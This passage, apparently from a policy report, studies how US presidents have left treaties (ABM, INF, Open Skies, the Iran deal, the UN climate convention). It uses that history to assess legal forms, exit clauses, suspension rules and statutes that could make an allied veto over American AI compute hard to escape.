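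The treaty ended for the US on 13 June 2002, six months after it gave notice. Two days later the head of the Pentagon's missile defence agency was in Fort Greely, Alaska, to break ground for interceptor silos, where preparatory work had begun in 2001. The treaty would have allowed a site built strictly for testing, as Boese (2002) points out in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, but the Pentagon said it could also use the interceptors in an emergency. By August it planned to test whether a ship's radar could track long-range missiles, which the treaty had prohibited.

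On the day of the notice, Senator Robert Byrd told the Senate that the decision to leave the ABM Treaty had "earthshaking implications" for national security. But Congress did nothing to stop the exit, and a lawsuit that 31 members of the House filed two days before the treaty ended failed. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. The day after the exit, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on offensive weapons that had never entered into force.

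Allied governments barely criticized the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in public, although two weeks before the US gave notice, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5 to support the treaty, with 62 abstentions. A European diplomat in Washington told Boese that the allies were quiet because they were resigned to a decision the US had already made, not because they agreed with it.

### The INF Treaty: free on the first day

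The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Its exit clause was almost identical to the ABM Treaty's, with the same test of supreme interests and the same six months' notice. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* says the president could decide that the test was met, and give notice, without consulting Congress.

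The US had a much stronger complaint when it left the INF Treaty. It accused Russia of developing and fielding a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and NATO allies agreed with the US. A White House fact sheet cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings. It also mentioned that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles in the banned range. Neither country had ever been a party to the treaty, so their freedom to build such missiles was hardly an extraordinary event, but it gave the US another reason to leave.

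President Trump said in October 2018 that he planned to end the INF Treaty. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to release the other side from its obligations, and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the US gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations.

The exit clause did not mention suspension. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) recounts that the State Department relied on customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind governments generally. Under those rules, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend the treaty. The US itself decided that Russia was in breach. Russia denied it, accused the US of violations of its own, and suspended the treaty too. The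 US formally remained a party for six months, but from the first day the treaty no longer limited what it could build.

The Pentagon used that freedom within weeks. In March 2019 a spokeswoman said it would start making parts for ground-launched cruise missiles, work that would have been inconsistent with US obligations until 2 February. According to VOA's *US to Start Making Parts for Ground-Launched Cruise Missile Systems*, she said the Pentagon could reverse the work if Russia complied before August.

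Some of the preparation began before the suspension. In *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, Defense Secretary Mark Esper (2019) said that the Pentagon's research on these missiles began in 2017 and described it as compliant with the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* notes that Congress, in the defence act for fiscal year 2018, required a programme to develop a road-mobile cruise missile with a range that the treaty banned. Congress then approved $48 million for research in 2019. Research on paper did not violate the treaty, so legislators could fund the first stage of a banned weapon while the US was still a party in good standing.

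The US formally left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. On 18 August it carried out the first missile test that the treaty would have barred. It launched a cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, California, which hit its target after more than 500 kilometres, according to the Defense Department's *Missile Launch*. It tested a ballistic missile on 12 December. *U.S. Tests Second Medium-Range Missile* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that the team behind the December launch started preparing after the February suspension and flew the missile nine months after the contract award, a process that typically takes 24 months. The contract was therefore awarded in about March, early in the notice period.

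Flight testing was the most visible step, and both tests came after the formal exit, so the notice period may have delayed them. But if the August missile wasn't ready any sooner, the notice period may have delayed nothing.

The Democratic-led House tried to cut funding for the new missiles, which the Republican-led Senate supported. The compromise of December 2019 barred the Pentagon from using that year's funds to buy or deploy such missiles, but let it continue developing and testing them.

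Trump's first announcement had dismayed European governments. By February they backed the decision, and NATO's secretary general said all the allies fully supported it. German Chancellor Angela Merkel blamed years of Russian violations, but complained that the US and Russia had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe" and left the Europeans sitting there.

Withdrawal gave the US the right to build the missiles, but allies could still refuse to host them. Ground-launched missiles of this range are of little use against Russia or China unless they are based in a nearby country. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* reported that no country had offered to host them by the time the treaty ended. Australia's prime minister all but ruled it out, and South Korea said it had no plans to consider it. Allies that host part of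 a country's compute would be in a similar position.

### The Open Skies Treaty: Congress asked for 120 days and got none

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let 34 countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The flights mattered less to the US than to its European allies, most of which had no spy satellites. The treaty's exit clause was simpler than those in the ABM and INF treaties. A party could leave for any reason on six months' notice, and the remaining members had to hold a conference on the consequences within 60 days of that notice.

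Congress anticipated the withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty and in 2019 passed a law requiring the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other parties notice. On 22 May 2020 the administration gave notice to the other parties and told Congress the same day. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended this by arguing that the 120-day rule was unconstitutional.

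The US again cited Russian violations as its reason for leaving, this time from the Open Skies Treaty. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and had refused flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Germany, France and several other European governments shared these complaints but regretted the decision and said they would stay in the treaty. The members' conference in July did not change the president's mind, and the US withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

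That was 19 days after Trump had lost the presidential election and 59 days before Biden took office. If the administration had told Congress on 22 May and waited the required 120 days, the earliest it could have given notice was 19 September. The six months would then have run until 19 March 2021, and Biden, who had criticised the exit, would have inherited a notice he could still cancel. Ignoring the statute therefore kept the decision within one president's term. A delay would protect a compute veto far more if it ran past the next inauguration than if it ended just before, even if the difference were only a few weeks.

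The US had two old OC-135B jets for Open Skies flights. In March 2020, more than two months before the withdrawal notice, Esper told senators that he would not pay for replacements until the president had decided whether to stay in the treaty. After the exit, the Air Force retired both planes and flew them to its storage yard in Arizona in May and June 2021.

In late May, several months into Biden's presidency, his administration told Russia that the US would not rejoin, citing Russia's failure to return to compliance. Russia left the treaty that December. The US's lack of observation planes was probably not decisive, since a government can buy them or borrow an ally's. But every month outside the treaty gave Biden another reason to stay out.

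### The Iran nuclear deal: out in a day

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the US, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the others eased their sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. In November 2015 the State Department wrote about it to Mike Pompeo, who was then a member of the House and was secretary of state when the US left the deal. The department explained that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, that nobody had signed it, and that it rested on political commitments.

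The Iran deal had no exit clause because it was not legally binding. It did set out a dispute procedure lasting several weeks, after which a participant with an unresolved complaint could stop carrying out its commitments. Trump did not use this procedure. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the US was leaving and signed a memorandum ordering officials to restore the sanctions. He objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region, and that its main limits would expire. He could not point to a proven breach, since UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits.

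The US reimposed sanctions in two stages. Companies had 90 days, until 6 August, to end their business in areas such as gold, metals and cars, and 180 days, until 4 November, to stop buying Iranian oil and dealing with Iran's central bank. These periods protected companies that had signed contracts in good faith. They were not a notice period for Iran, because the US promise to Iran had ended on the first day.

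The US left the Iran agreement so quickly partly because Congress had never repealed the main sanctions. Presidents suspended them with waivers that lasted a few months at a time, so the relief continued only as long as a president kept signing. When Trump renewed the waivers in January 2018, he warned that it would be the last time. The next deadline was 12 May, and if he had done nothing, important sanctions would have returned automatically. An allied veto over AI compute should have the opposite default, with the computers shutting down unless someone signs to keep them running.

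In October 2017 Trump refused to certify that the Iran deal was in the national interest, which gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions through a fast-track procedure. Congress did not restore them or pass anything to protect the deal. Trump withdrew seven months after the refusal, without needing Congress to act. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany said on the day he withdrew that they regretted the decision, and their governments then tried to preserve the deal without the US.

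Biden wanted to return to the deal, and indirect talks with Iran began in Vienna in April 2021. The deal had capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, but by then Iran was enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade. Its negotiators also wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again. The Americans answered that no president could give one, and the talks failed. The American exit had made later American promises less credible, and Iran had meanwhile expanded an enrichment program that it was unwilling to give up.

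### The January 2026 order

The four exits were separate decisions, each made after a long public argument. On 7 January 2026, by contrast, Trump told the government in a single order to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, with departments to begin immediately. McBrien (2026), in *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*, explains that the list came from a review Trump had ordered eleven months earlier of every international body and treaty to which the US belonged. He gave one reason for leaving all 66, that membership was contrary to the interests of the United States.

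Most of the entries were minor bodies, such as the International Energy Forum and the Partnership for Atlantic Cooperation. The important one was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries negotiate on climate. The Senate had approved it unanimously in 1992. Nearly every country belongs to it, and no other country has left. Under its exit clause, a member must give a year's notice but doesn't have to give a reason.

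Reuters' *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* cited legal experts who thought the exit might be illegal without congressional approval. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find the case for a congressional role compelling but expect it to fail in practice. Congress had kept funding work under the convention but had not passed a law against leaving, and the courts had avoided the issue in earlier cases.

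The order matters to anyone designing a compute veto because it makes withdrawal routine. A president trying to escape the veto could put the compute agreement on a list with dozens of others, and opponents would have to notice it, understand it and mobilise while also defending the rest.

### Could a later president rejoin without the Senate?

Under international law, a later president could return to the climate convention quickly. A country becomes a party 90 days after it submits the required document, and can join the Paris Agreement, a later accord under the convention, 30 days after submitting another. Nevitt and Patel calculate that the US could be back in both within 120 days of a new president taking office in 2029.

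US law is less clear. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith, whose work Nevitt and Patel draw on, describes three routes:

1. The president asks the Senate for a new two-thirds vote.
2. The president rejoins by a procedure that needs no vote, for instance by treating the convention as an executive agreement.
3. The president relies on the consent that the Senate gave in 1992.

A two-thirds vote on a climate treaty would be very hard to win today. Nevitt and Patel think the third route, rejoining under the Senate's 1992 resolution, is the most likely and the easiest to defend. The resolution authorised the US to take part in the convention, and nothing in its text limits that to a single unbroken membership. They argue that if a president can leave without the Senate, a later president should be able to rejoin under consent the Senate has never withdrawn. Congress could close this route by passing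 a law cancelling that consent.

The argument for a new vote is that senators in 1992 consented to a single act of ratification, and the president used up that consent by ratifying. Since a treaty is federal law, a president who rejoins one is making law again, and the Senate has a part in making law. The third route also has the odd result that successive presidents could leave and rejoin a treaty for decades on the basis of one old vote.

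Nevitt and Patel probably have the better case for the climate convention, because the US would rejoin the same text that the Senate approved. Their case would be weaker for an agreement that the remaining members had amended after the US left. Nobody can be sure whether a court would hear the dispute or how it would rule. For a compute treaty, the Senate could settle the matter in advance by stating in its resolution of approval that its consent survives a withdrawal.

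The Paris Agreement shows that rejoining can be easy. Obama joined it without a Senate vote, Trump left, Biden rejoined soon after taking office, and Trump left again at the start of his second term. Biden could rejoin because the agreement was open to any party to the UN climate convention, had kept running without the US, and required no one's consent at home or abroad. The Iran deal had none of these advantages by 2021, because Iran had changed its position and its terms. An agreement on compute would probably be more like the Iran deal, because the allies would have to decide whether to hand back voting shares, chips and access to a country that had just left.

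### What the exits mean for a compute veto

| Agreement | Legal form | Notice | US free to act | Soon afterwards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Silo groundbreaking in Alaska after 2 days | None |
| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 February 2019, by suspension; formal exit on 2 August | Barred missile test 16 days after formal exit | None |
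| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Both aircraft in storage by June 2021 | Biden declined in 2021 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | None | 8 May 2018 | Sanctions back after 90 and 180 days | Talks failed |
| UN climate convention | Article II treaty | Exit ordered on 7 January 2026 | One year after formal notice | | Possible; need for a Senate vote disputed |

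A withdrawal clause that requires an extraordinary event would hardly slow a president who wanted to use compute for a forbidden purpose. The ABM notice met the same requirement in a paragraph, and a president could as easily write that a rival country's AI progress had jeopardised the supreme interests of the US. Even if every ally thought the claim absurd, the words "if it decides" would leave the judgement to the president.

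The notice period is the more useful part of an exit clause, but only while the US keeps obeying the agreement. To copy the INF exit, a president would need to accuse an ally of a breach, perhaps of letting a rival steal model weights or withholding promised chips. With eight founding allies, a president could usually find a complaint to make against one of them.

The law offers some protection, because its rules on suspension are stricter for treaties with many members. If one ally's breach specially affects a member, that member may suspend the treaty only between itself and that ally. To stop performing altogether, it would have to show that the breach had radically changed every member's position. A president might ignore the difference, but officials and company lawyers would have a clear reason to object. A treaty with nine parties is therefore safer than a set of two-party agreements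 with the same content.

Preparation is a harder problem. Silo sites and missile research were legal before the withdrawals because the treaties banned the end product more strictly than the steps towards it. A compute agreement that only forbade a giant training run would have the same gap. During the notice period, a company could gather the data, install the chips, test the code on small models and be ready to start the run the day after the period ended. A drafter who wants the notice period to delay the president also has to put some of these steps under the veto, or at least give the allies the right to see them.

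Missile defence still took years to build after the US left the ABM Treaty. The Pentagon planned to have its first six silos in Alaska in September 2004, more than two years after the exit, and Russia's defence minister could dismiss the whole system as "virtual" and wait. Allies in a compute agreement would not have that time if the data centres were already running permitted work, because the operators would only have to switch them to a different task.

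The same speed makes a later return much less valuable. Biden could at least try to repair the Iran deal, because leaving it had not affected who would win the next election. If a president left a compute agreement to stay in power and succeeded, there might be no later president who wanted to rejoin. The allies should judge the veto by what it prevents in the first weeks after an exit.

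## Choosing the legal form and writing the exit clause

The legal form and exit clause that drafters choose for an allied veto agreement affect how quickly a president can lawfully leave it and what obligations the US still has afterwards. They can give officials and companies a reason to refuse an order and give the allies time to act, but like any legal veto, they cannot stop a computer from running.

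### How a president would leave each form

A political commitment is the easiest form to leave, because it creates at most moral and political reasons to comply (Congressional Research Service, 2023). A president can drop one by announcement, as Trump dropped the Iran deal. Congress would at least know what the president had promised. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because it feared that presidents were making commitments abroad without its knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties, and in 2022 Congress extended it to important non-binding instruments.

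A sole executive agreement binds the US in international law, but a president can make one quickly because it doesn't need a vote in Congress, and a later president can end it without a vote too. The Congressional Research Service lists several recent trade deals that administrations concluded without Congress's advance approval, including one on critical minerals with Japan in March 2023. A president could give allies a veto over AI compute just as quickly, and the next president could end it as soon as the agreement's exit clause allowed.

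A congressional-executive agreement lets Congress set conditions on leaving. NAFTA's easy exit was typical of trade agreements. The Congressional Research Service (2016) found that every US free trade agreement in force in September 2016 let a party leave on notice. One advantage of the form is that the law Congress passes to approve the agreement can itself ban unapproved training runs, and that ban can stay in force after withdrawal until Congress repeals it.

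An Article II treaty needs more votes at the start, which many people assume makes it last longer. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, examined 7,966 US agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 and found that Article II treaties outlast comparable congressional-executive agreements. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko counted an agreement as failed once it dropped off the government's yearly list of treaties in force, although governments often intend an agreement to expire. For example, the US made four food deals with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. In a sample of 76 US agreements, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have an end date.

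Nyarko's figures mix breakouts with planned endings, so they seem to be of limited use to a drafter who needs to know how often presidents break out of each form. Presidents left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties without a vote, though all three were Article II treaties. The Article II form does give senators the chance to attach conditions to their consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* explains.

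A jointly owned organisation is harder to leave because it owns assets. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the US, its allies and leading companies develop frontier AI together, with the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The US leads that programme, while allies share the costs and get access to technology and aircraft based partly on how much they pay.

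Joint ownership of the chips would be a useful addition to a treaty but a weak substitute for one. Suppose a company registered in the Netherlands owns the chips, and the allied governments own shares in it. If a president withdraws from the treaty, the company still owns the chips and its contracts with American data centres continue, so the president would have to seize the chips or order the operators to break their contracts. The owners could then sue over a financial loss, which is a much simpler basis for standing than a senator's lost vote. But a court might award them money instead of the chips, and a president about to gain permanent power would gladly pay. The operators would also probably obey the order before challenging it, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

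| Form | Who approves it | How a president leaves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The president | Announces it, with immediate effect | A political cost |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Gives the notice that the text requires | Claims from before the exit |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities of both houses | Gives notice, unless Congress has set other conditions | The approving law, until Congress repeals it |
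| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Gives notice, unless the Senate has set other conditions | Claims from before the exit |
| Jointly owned organisation or contract | Its members or owners | Gives notice, then has to seize the machines or override the contracts | Ownership, contracts and a right to compensation |

### Leaving out the exit clause

A drafter who wants a permanent veto might leave out an exit clause, as many treaties do. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) cites a study of 142 randomly chosen agreements, in which 60% had an exit clause but more than half of the security agreements did not.

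If a treaty has no exit clause, default rules apply, most of them from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 56, a party to such a treaty can withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

The exception for the treaty's nature is a serious problem for an allied veto. Helfer describes how the lawyers who prepared the convention disagreed about which treaties the exception should cover. In 1963 one of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed letting countries leave alliances, agreements on technical cooperation and treaties that set up international organisations. Under his proposal, disarmament treaties and treaties for maintaining peace would continue indefinitely. A compute agreement could fit either group. Forethought's proposal would create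 an international organisation for technical cooperation, and a president's lawyers would describe it that way. The allies would answer that its purpose was to keep a dangerous capability under control, as a disarmament treaty does.

The presumption against leaving sometimes holds. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that countries could not leave it, and the UN secretary-general took the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. Denmark refused. North Korea seems to have accepted the result, since it sent the committee a long-overdue report in 2000.

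The US is less likely to give way. It signed the Vienna Convention in April 1970, and President Nixon sent it to the Senate the next year (US Senate, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1971), but the Senate has never approved it. The US accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law, though Helfer says it is an open question whether Article 56 is one of them. The US gave no notice period when it left the consular protocol in 2005. A treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal could therefore give the allies less warning than one with an ordinary exit clause. If the parties want to rule out withdrawal, they should say so in the text, perhaps by allowing it only with every party's consent.

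### Setting conditions and a notice period

Most exit clauses let a country leave for any reason on six or twelve months' notice. Helfer describes the usual notice as a formal letter of two or three paragraphs. The supreme-interests test, common in arms control treaties, added only a paragraph to the US notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The test would matter more if someone else, such as a panel of judges or a majority of the other parties, had to agree that it was met. Governments seldom accept that in arms control, and the US would probably resist it here.

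A drafter can more easily get a longer wait before withdrawal, and the Paris Agreement shows how much that can achieve. Members could not give notice in its first three years and then had to wait another twelve months. Trump announced the US exit on 1 June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Huikuri and Shim (2024) note in *Never Let Me Go* that the US was out for only 107 days before Biden brought it back. When Trump left again in 2025, the three years were long over and only the twelve months applied. A no-notice period that starts when the treaty does protects against withdrawal by the president who signs it and perhaps the next one, but a president who wants to leave may take office after it has expired.

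Notice periods of the usual length leave a president plenty of time. If a president gives notice on the first day of a four-year term and the notice period is *N* months, the president has

$$48 - N$$

months of that term in which the US is free of the agreement. That is 42 months after six months' notice, 36 after a year and 24 after two years. Only a four-year notice period would carry every exit past the next inauguration.

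A drafter could instead make withdrawal take effect twelve months after notice or sixty days after the next presidential inauguration, whichever came later. A president who cancelled the election would never lawfully reach that date. A re-elected president would, but voters would have known about the notice when they voted. The 1949 Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims provide some precedent for tying an exit to events, since a country that gives notice during a war stays bound until peace. But a president with a good reason to leave could have to wait four years, which is a very long time in AI.

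North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) exposed a different weakness. The NPT bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, but any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in danger. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, then suspended it on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its exit would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. The other members have never settled whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

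The Vienna Convention lets a country cancel a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect but does not mention pausing one. A president could give notice early in the term, pause it with one day left in return for a concession, and then be able to leave on one day's notice for the rest of the term. The next president might claim to have inherited the paused notice. One sentence in the exit clause would prevent this by stating that a notice has no further effect once a party pauses or cancels it, and that any new notice must run for the full period.

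### Suspension for breach

Even a four-year notice period does little if a president can stop complying on the first day, as the US did with the INF Treaty. Most of the relevant law is in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a country to suspend a treaty when another party commits a material breach. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty without a legal basis or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The rules are stricter for multilateral treaties, but a president could still defend suspension by arguing that one ally's breach had radically changed every party's position.

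The convention also requires a country that wants to suspend a treaty on these grounds to notify the others first and normally wait at least three months for objections. The wait can be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which a president would surely claim. Under Article 62, a country can also suspend or leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A drafter can easily weaken a later claim of unforeseen change by writing into the treaty that the parties expect rapid and surprising progress in AI, including by rival countries.

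Article 60 lets the parties write their own rules on breach. An allied veto agreement should do so, because an exit clause that covers only withdrawal would still let a party escape the veto by suspension, which is quicker. The text could rule out suspending the veto and provide other remedies for an ally's misconduct, such as cutting off its access to models or withholding its share of the profits. An independent panel would decide whether a breach had occurred, and the veto would stay in force during its review.

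Taking away an ally's vote is a dangerous remedy because the US could use it to escape a veto. In Forethought's proposal, a major decision needs six of the nine founders, so four allies can block it. If the US could suspend the votes of two of those four, only seven founders would count, and the US and the four allies on its side would have the five votes needed. A president could then get past the veto by accusing two allies, without leaving or suspending the agreement. The drafters should therefore keep accused allies in the count until the panel has ruled.

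A panel might also make exits rarer. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a study that used machine learning to label a large set of treaties, found that procedures for settling disputes may lower the chance of withdrawal. Withdrawal was more likely when treaties had precise rules or gave powers to outside bodies, and an allied veto would need both. These are correlations, so they are weak evidence of how a panel would affect a particular president's decision.

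If the parties do allow suspension, Article 72 offers some protection by requiring a country that has suspended a treaty to avoid acts that would tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. A forbidden training run is such an act, since the country would still have the trained model when the veto resumed. The drafters should say this explicitly, because a president's lawyers would otherwise treat suspension as permission to do whatever the treaty had banned.

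### Obligations that survive exit

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a country that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it but remains responsible for what it did as a member. In a case against Trinidad and Tobago, for example, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its power to hear complaints about acts from before the country's exit took effect, even if their consequences continued afterwards. A treaty can override this default and make more of its obligations survive.

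The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, continues to cover investments made before a country's exit for 20 years afterward, one of the longest such periods. Italy left in January 2016. The following year Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim under the treaty because Italy had refused it permission to produce oil off the Adriatic coast. In 2022 an arbitration panel ordered Italy to pay more than €180 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left the treaty.

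An allied veto could have a similar tail. Chips that the project bought while the US was a member, and models trained on them, might stay under the veto for 20 years. The protection would be close to complete in the first weeks after an exit, when the allies need it most, and would shrink as operators replaced those chips with new ones outside the veto. The weakness is in enforcement, because the Energy Charter Treaty's tail works through awards of money, which would not undo a seizure of power.

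Personal liability might deter a leader more than a cost that falls on taxpayers. President Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court after the court's prosecutor began examining thousands of killings in his campaign against drugs. The exit took effect on 17 March 2019. Under the court's founding treaty, withdrawal does not affect matters the court was already considering, and judges later authorised an investigation of killings up to the day before the exit. In March 2025 the Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. That October, judges rejected his argument that the withdrawal had ended the court's jurisdiction.

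Duterte left office in 2022, and his successor's government handed him over. Had he still been president, the surviving jurisdiction would have had no practical effect. A similar clause in a compute agreement would frighten a leader who expected to lose power one day, and it might frighten the officials and engineers whose help the leader needed. It would do little to deter a leader confident of ruling for life.

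### Exit terms in draft AI treaties

The most detailed exit terms in any draft AI treaty come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the US and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor all large clusters of AI chips. The draft is meant to stop countries racing towards superintelligence rather than to stop a leader seizing power at home, but it also has to deal with a member that wants its compute back.

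Article XV of the draft sets the usual supreme-interests test and requires twelve months' notice. During those months, the departing country must help the others ensure that it cannot train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it remains exposed to what the draft calls "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

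Under the article, a country that left the agreement would lose the machines it needed to use its new freedom. Withdrawal usually carries no such penalty, and a country that left the ABM Treaty was free to build missile defences. The penalty is the right aim for an allied veto, because a president who had to give up the compute in order to leave would have no reason to leave to gain control of it.

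Much depends on whether anyone could make a departing country comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for these terms and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT. China might plausibly threaten American data centres, but a president would know that Canada and the Netherlands would not. The threat of protective actions would therefore add little to an allied agreement, and compliance with the duty to disable the chips would depend on the good faith of the president trying to escape it. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger options, such as chip licences that other countries could stop renewing.

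Like the INF Treaty, Article XV does not prevent a country from suspending its obligations over an alleged breach, and neither does the draft's article on disputes. A president could suspend them on the first day and keep the chips running while the twelve months passed.

Forethought's draft treaty has no exit article, and its amendment rule makes the omission worse. Amendments don't have to pass the founder test, so the US could use its initial vote share of about 78% to add an exit clause requiring only one day's notice, and then leave. Scher and colleagues avoid this by requiring consensus on their executive council, whose first members would be the US and China. An allied agreement should at least require every founder's consent to changes in the rules on exit, suspension and amendment.

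The text should also keep the interim terms in force until new ones replace them. Forethought promises definitive terms by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes sooner, but does not say what happens if the parties fail to agree by then. A president could stall the talks past the deadline and declare the interim veto over.

### The case for a right to leave

Making exit very hard does harm mainly before a treaty exists, because fewer countries agree to join and those that do make shallower commitments. Governments sign with little knowledge of how an agreement will turn out, and Helfer compares the exit clause to an insurance policy against a bad result. The clause also gives an unhappy government an alternative to staying in and cheating. Koremenos thinks the US would probably have refused to join the 1962 coffee agreement, which supported prices through export quotas, without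 an end date. That agreement expired on schedule, and its members negotiated new ones as their interests changed.

Countries use exit clauses less often than the famous cases suggest. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5%, had lost a member this way, so the exits were concentrated in a small share of treaties that had gone badly for several countries. These figures cannot predict what would happen to a veto over AI compute, but they suggest that an exit clause alone does not cause most members to leave.

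Democracies have a particular reason to want a way out of treaties: their voters change their minds. Huikuri and Shim studied the exit terms of 2,536 treaties that protect foreign investors. They found that democracies whose companies invest abroad prefer shorter commitments with other democracies but accept long ones with autocracies, whose promises are harder to trust. They cite Germany's nuclear phase-out as a policy change that led to a costly dispute with investors. In those treaties, the country with more bargaining power usually locks in a weaker partner. An allied veto would have to lock in the US, which has the most bargaining power and whose future conduct the treaty is meant to guard against, so the allies should expect Washington to press hard for an easy exit.

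An elected US government could also have good reasons to leave. An ally might come under authoritarian rule and sell its vote, or several allies might block a defensive use of AI during an attack. The project might turn out to be badly run or unsafe. Voters might have chosen a candidate who promised to leave. Without a way to leave, foreign governments that those voters did not elect would have a permanent say over a large part of their economy, which a treaty meant to protect democracy should not allow lightly.

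The exit clause can solve part of the problem by separating the right to leave the organisation from the right to take the compute. It could let the US stop paying, give up its seat and build its own new data centres, while the existing machines stayed under the veto or shut down. This would satisfy a government that had lost faith in the project, but not one that wanted to use the project's computers immediately.

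The treaty could also require the legislature's consent to withdrawal. The exit clause might say that a notice has no effect without a certified copy of a resolution approving withdrawal, passed by both houses of Congress. The other parties could accept the same duty towards their own parliaments. As Helfer explains, an exit that breaks the treaty's conditions is ineffective in international law, and the country remains a party. The official who receives notices could therefore reject an incomplete one on the day it arrived, without waiting for an American court to decide who holds the power to withdraw. American officials and companies would also have a simple way to tell whether the veto still bound them.

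A president whose party controls both houses of Congress could win approval for the exit, particularly during a real or invented emergency. Requiring a two-thirds vote in the Senate would be safer against such a president, but it would also let a minority keep the country in an agreement that most voters wanted to leave. Requiring simple majorities in both houses and a notice period that runs past the next inauguration seems a better balance. This would let a government with a good case leave, while making one with a bad case argue for it in public with the veto still in force.

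## Forbidding withdrawal by statute

A treaty can require a vote in Congress before the United States withdraws, and Congress can impose the same requirement by statute. It has done so once, in 2023, barring presidents from withdrawing the country from NATO on their own. That law is the obvious model for protecting an allied veto over compute. Congress could also regulate the computers directly, so that withdrawal would not free a president to use them.

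### The Kaine-Rubio provision

Senators Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, sponsored the NATO provision, and Congress passed it in December 2023 as part of the annual defence act. Donald Trump was then out of office, and *Congress approves bill barring presidents from unilaterally exiting NATO*, from Kaine's office, mentions long-standing concern that he might leave the alliance if he returned. Rubio has since become Trump's secretary of state, the official who would normally handle a withdrawal.

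A statute in Title 22 of the U.S. Code forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act. Because the ban covers suspension, the president can't use the method that freed the US from its INF Treaty obligations on the first day of the notice period. But an act of Congress needs only ordinary majorities, so a president could withdraw even if more than a third of the Senate objected.

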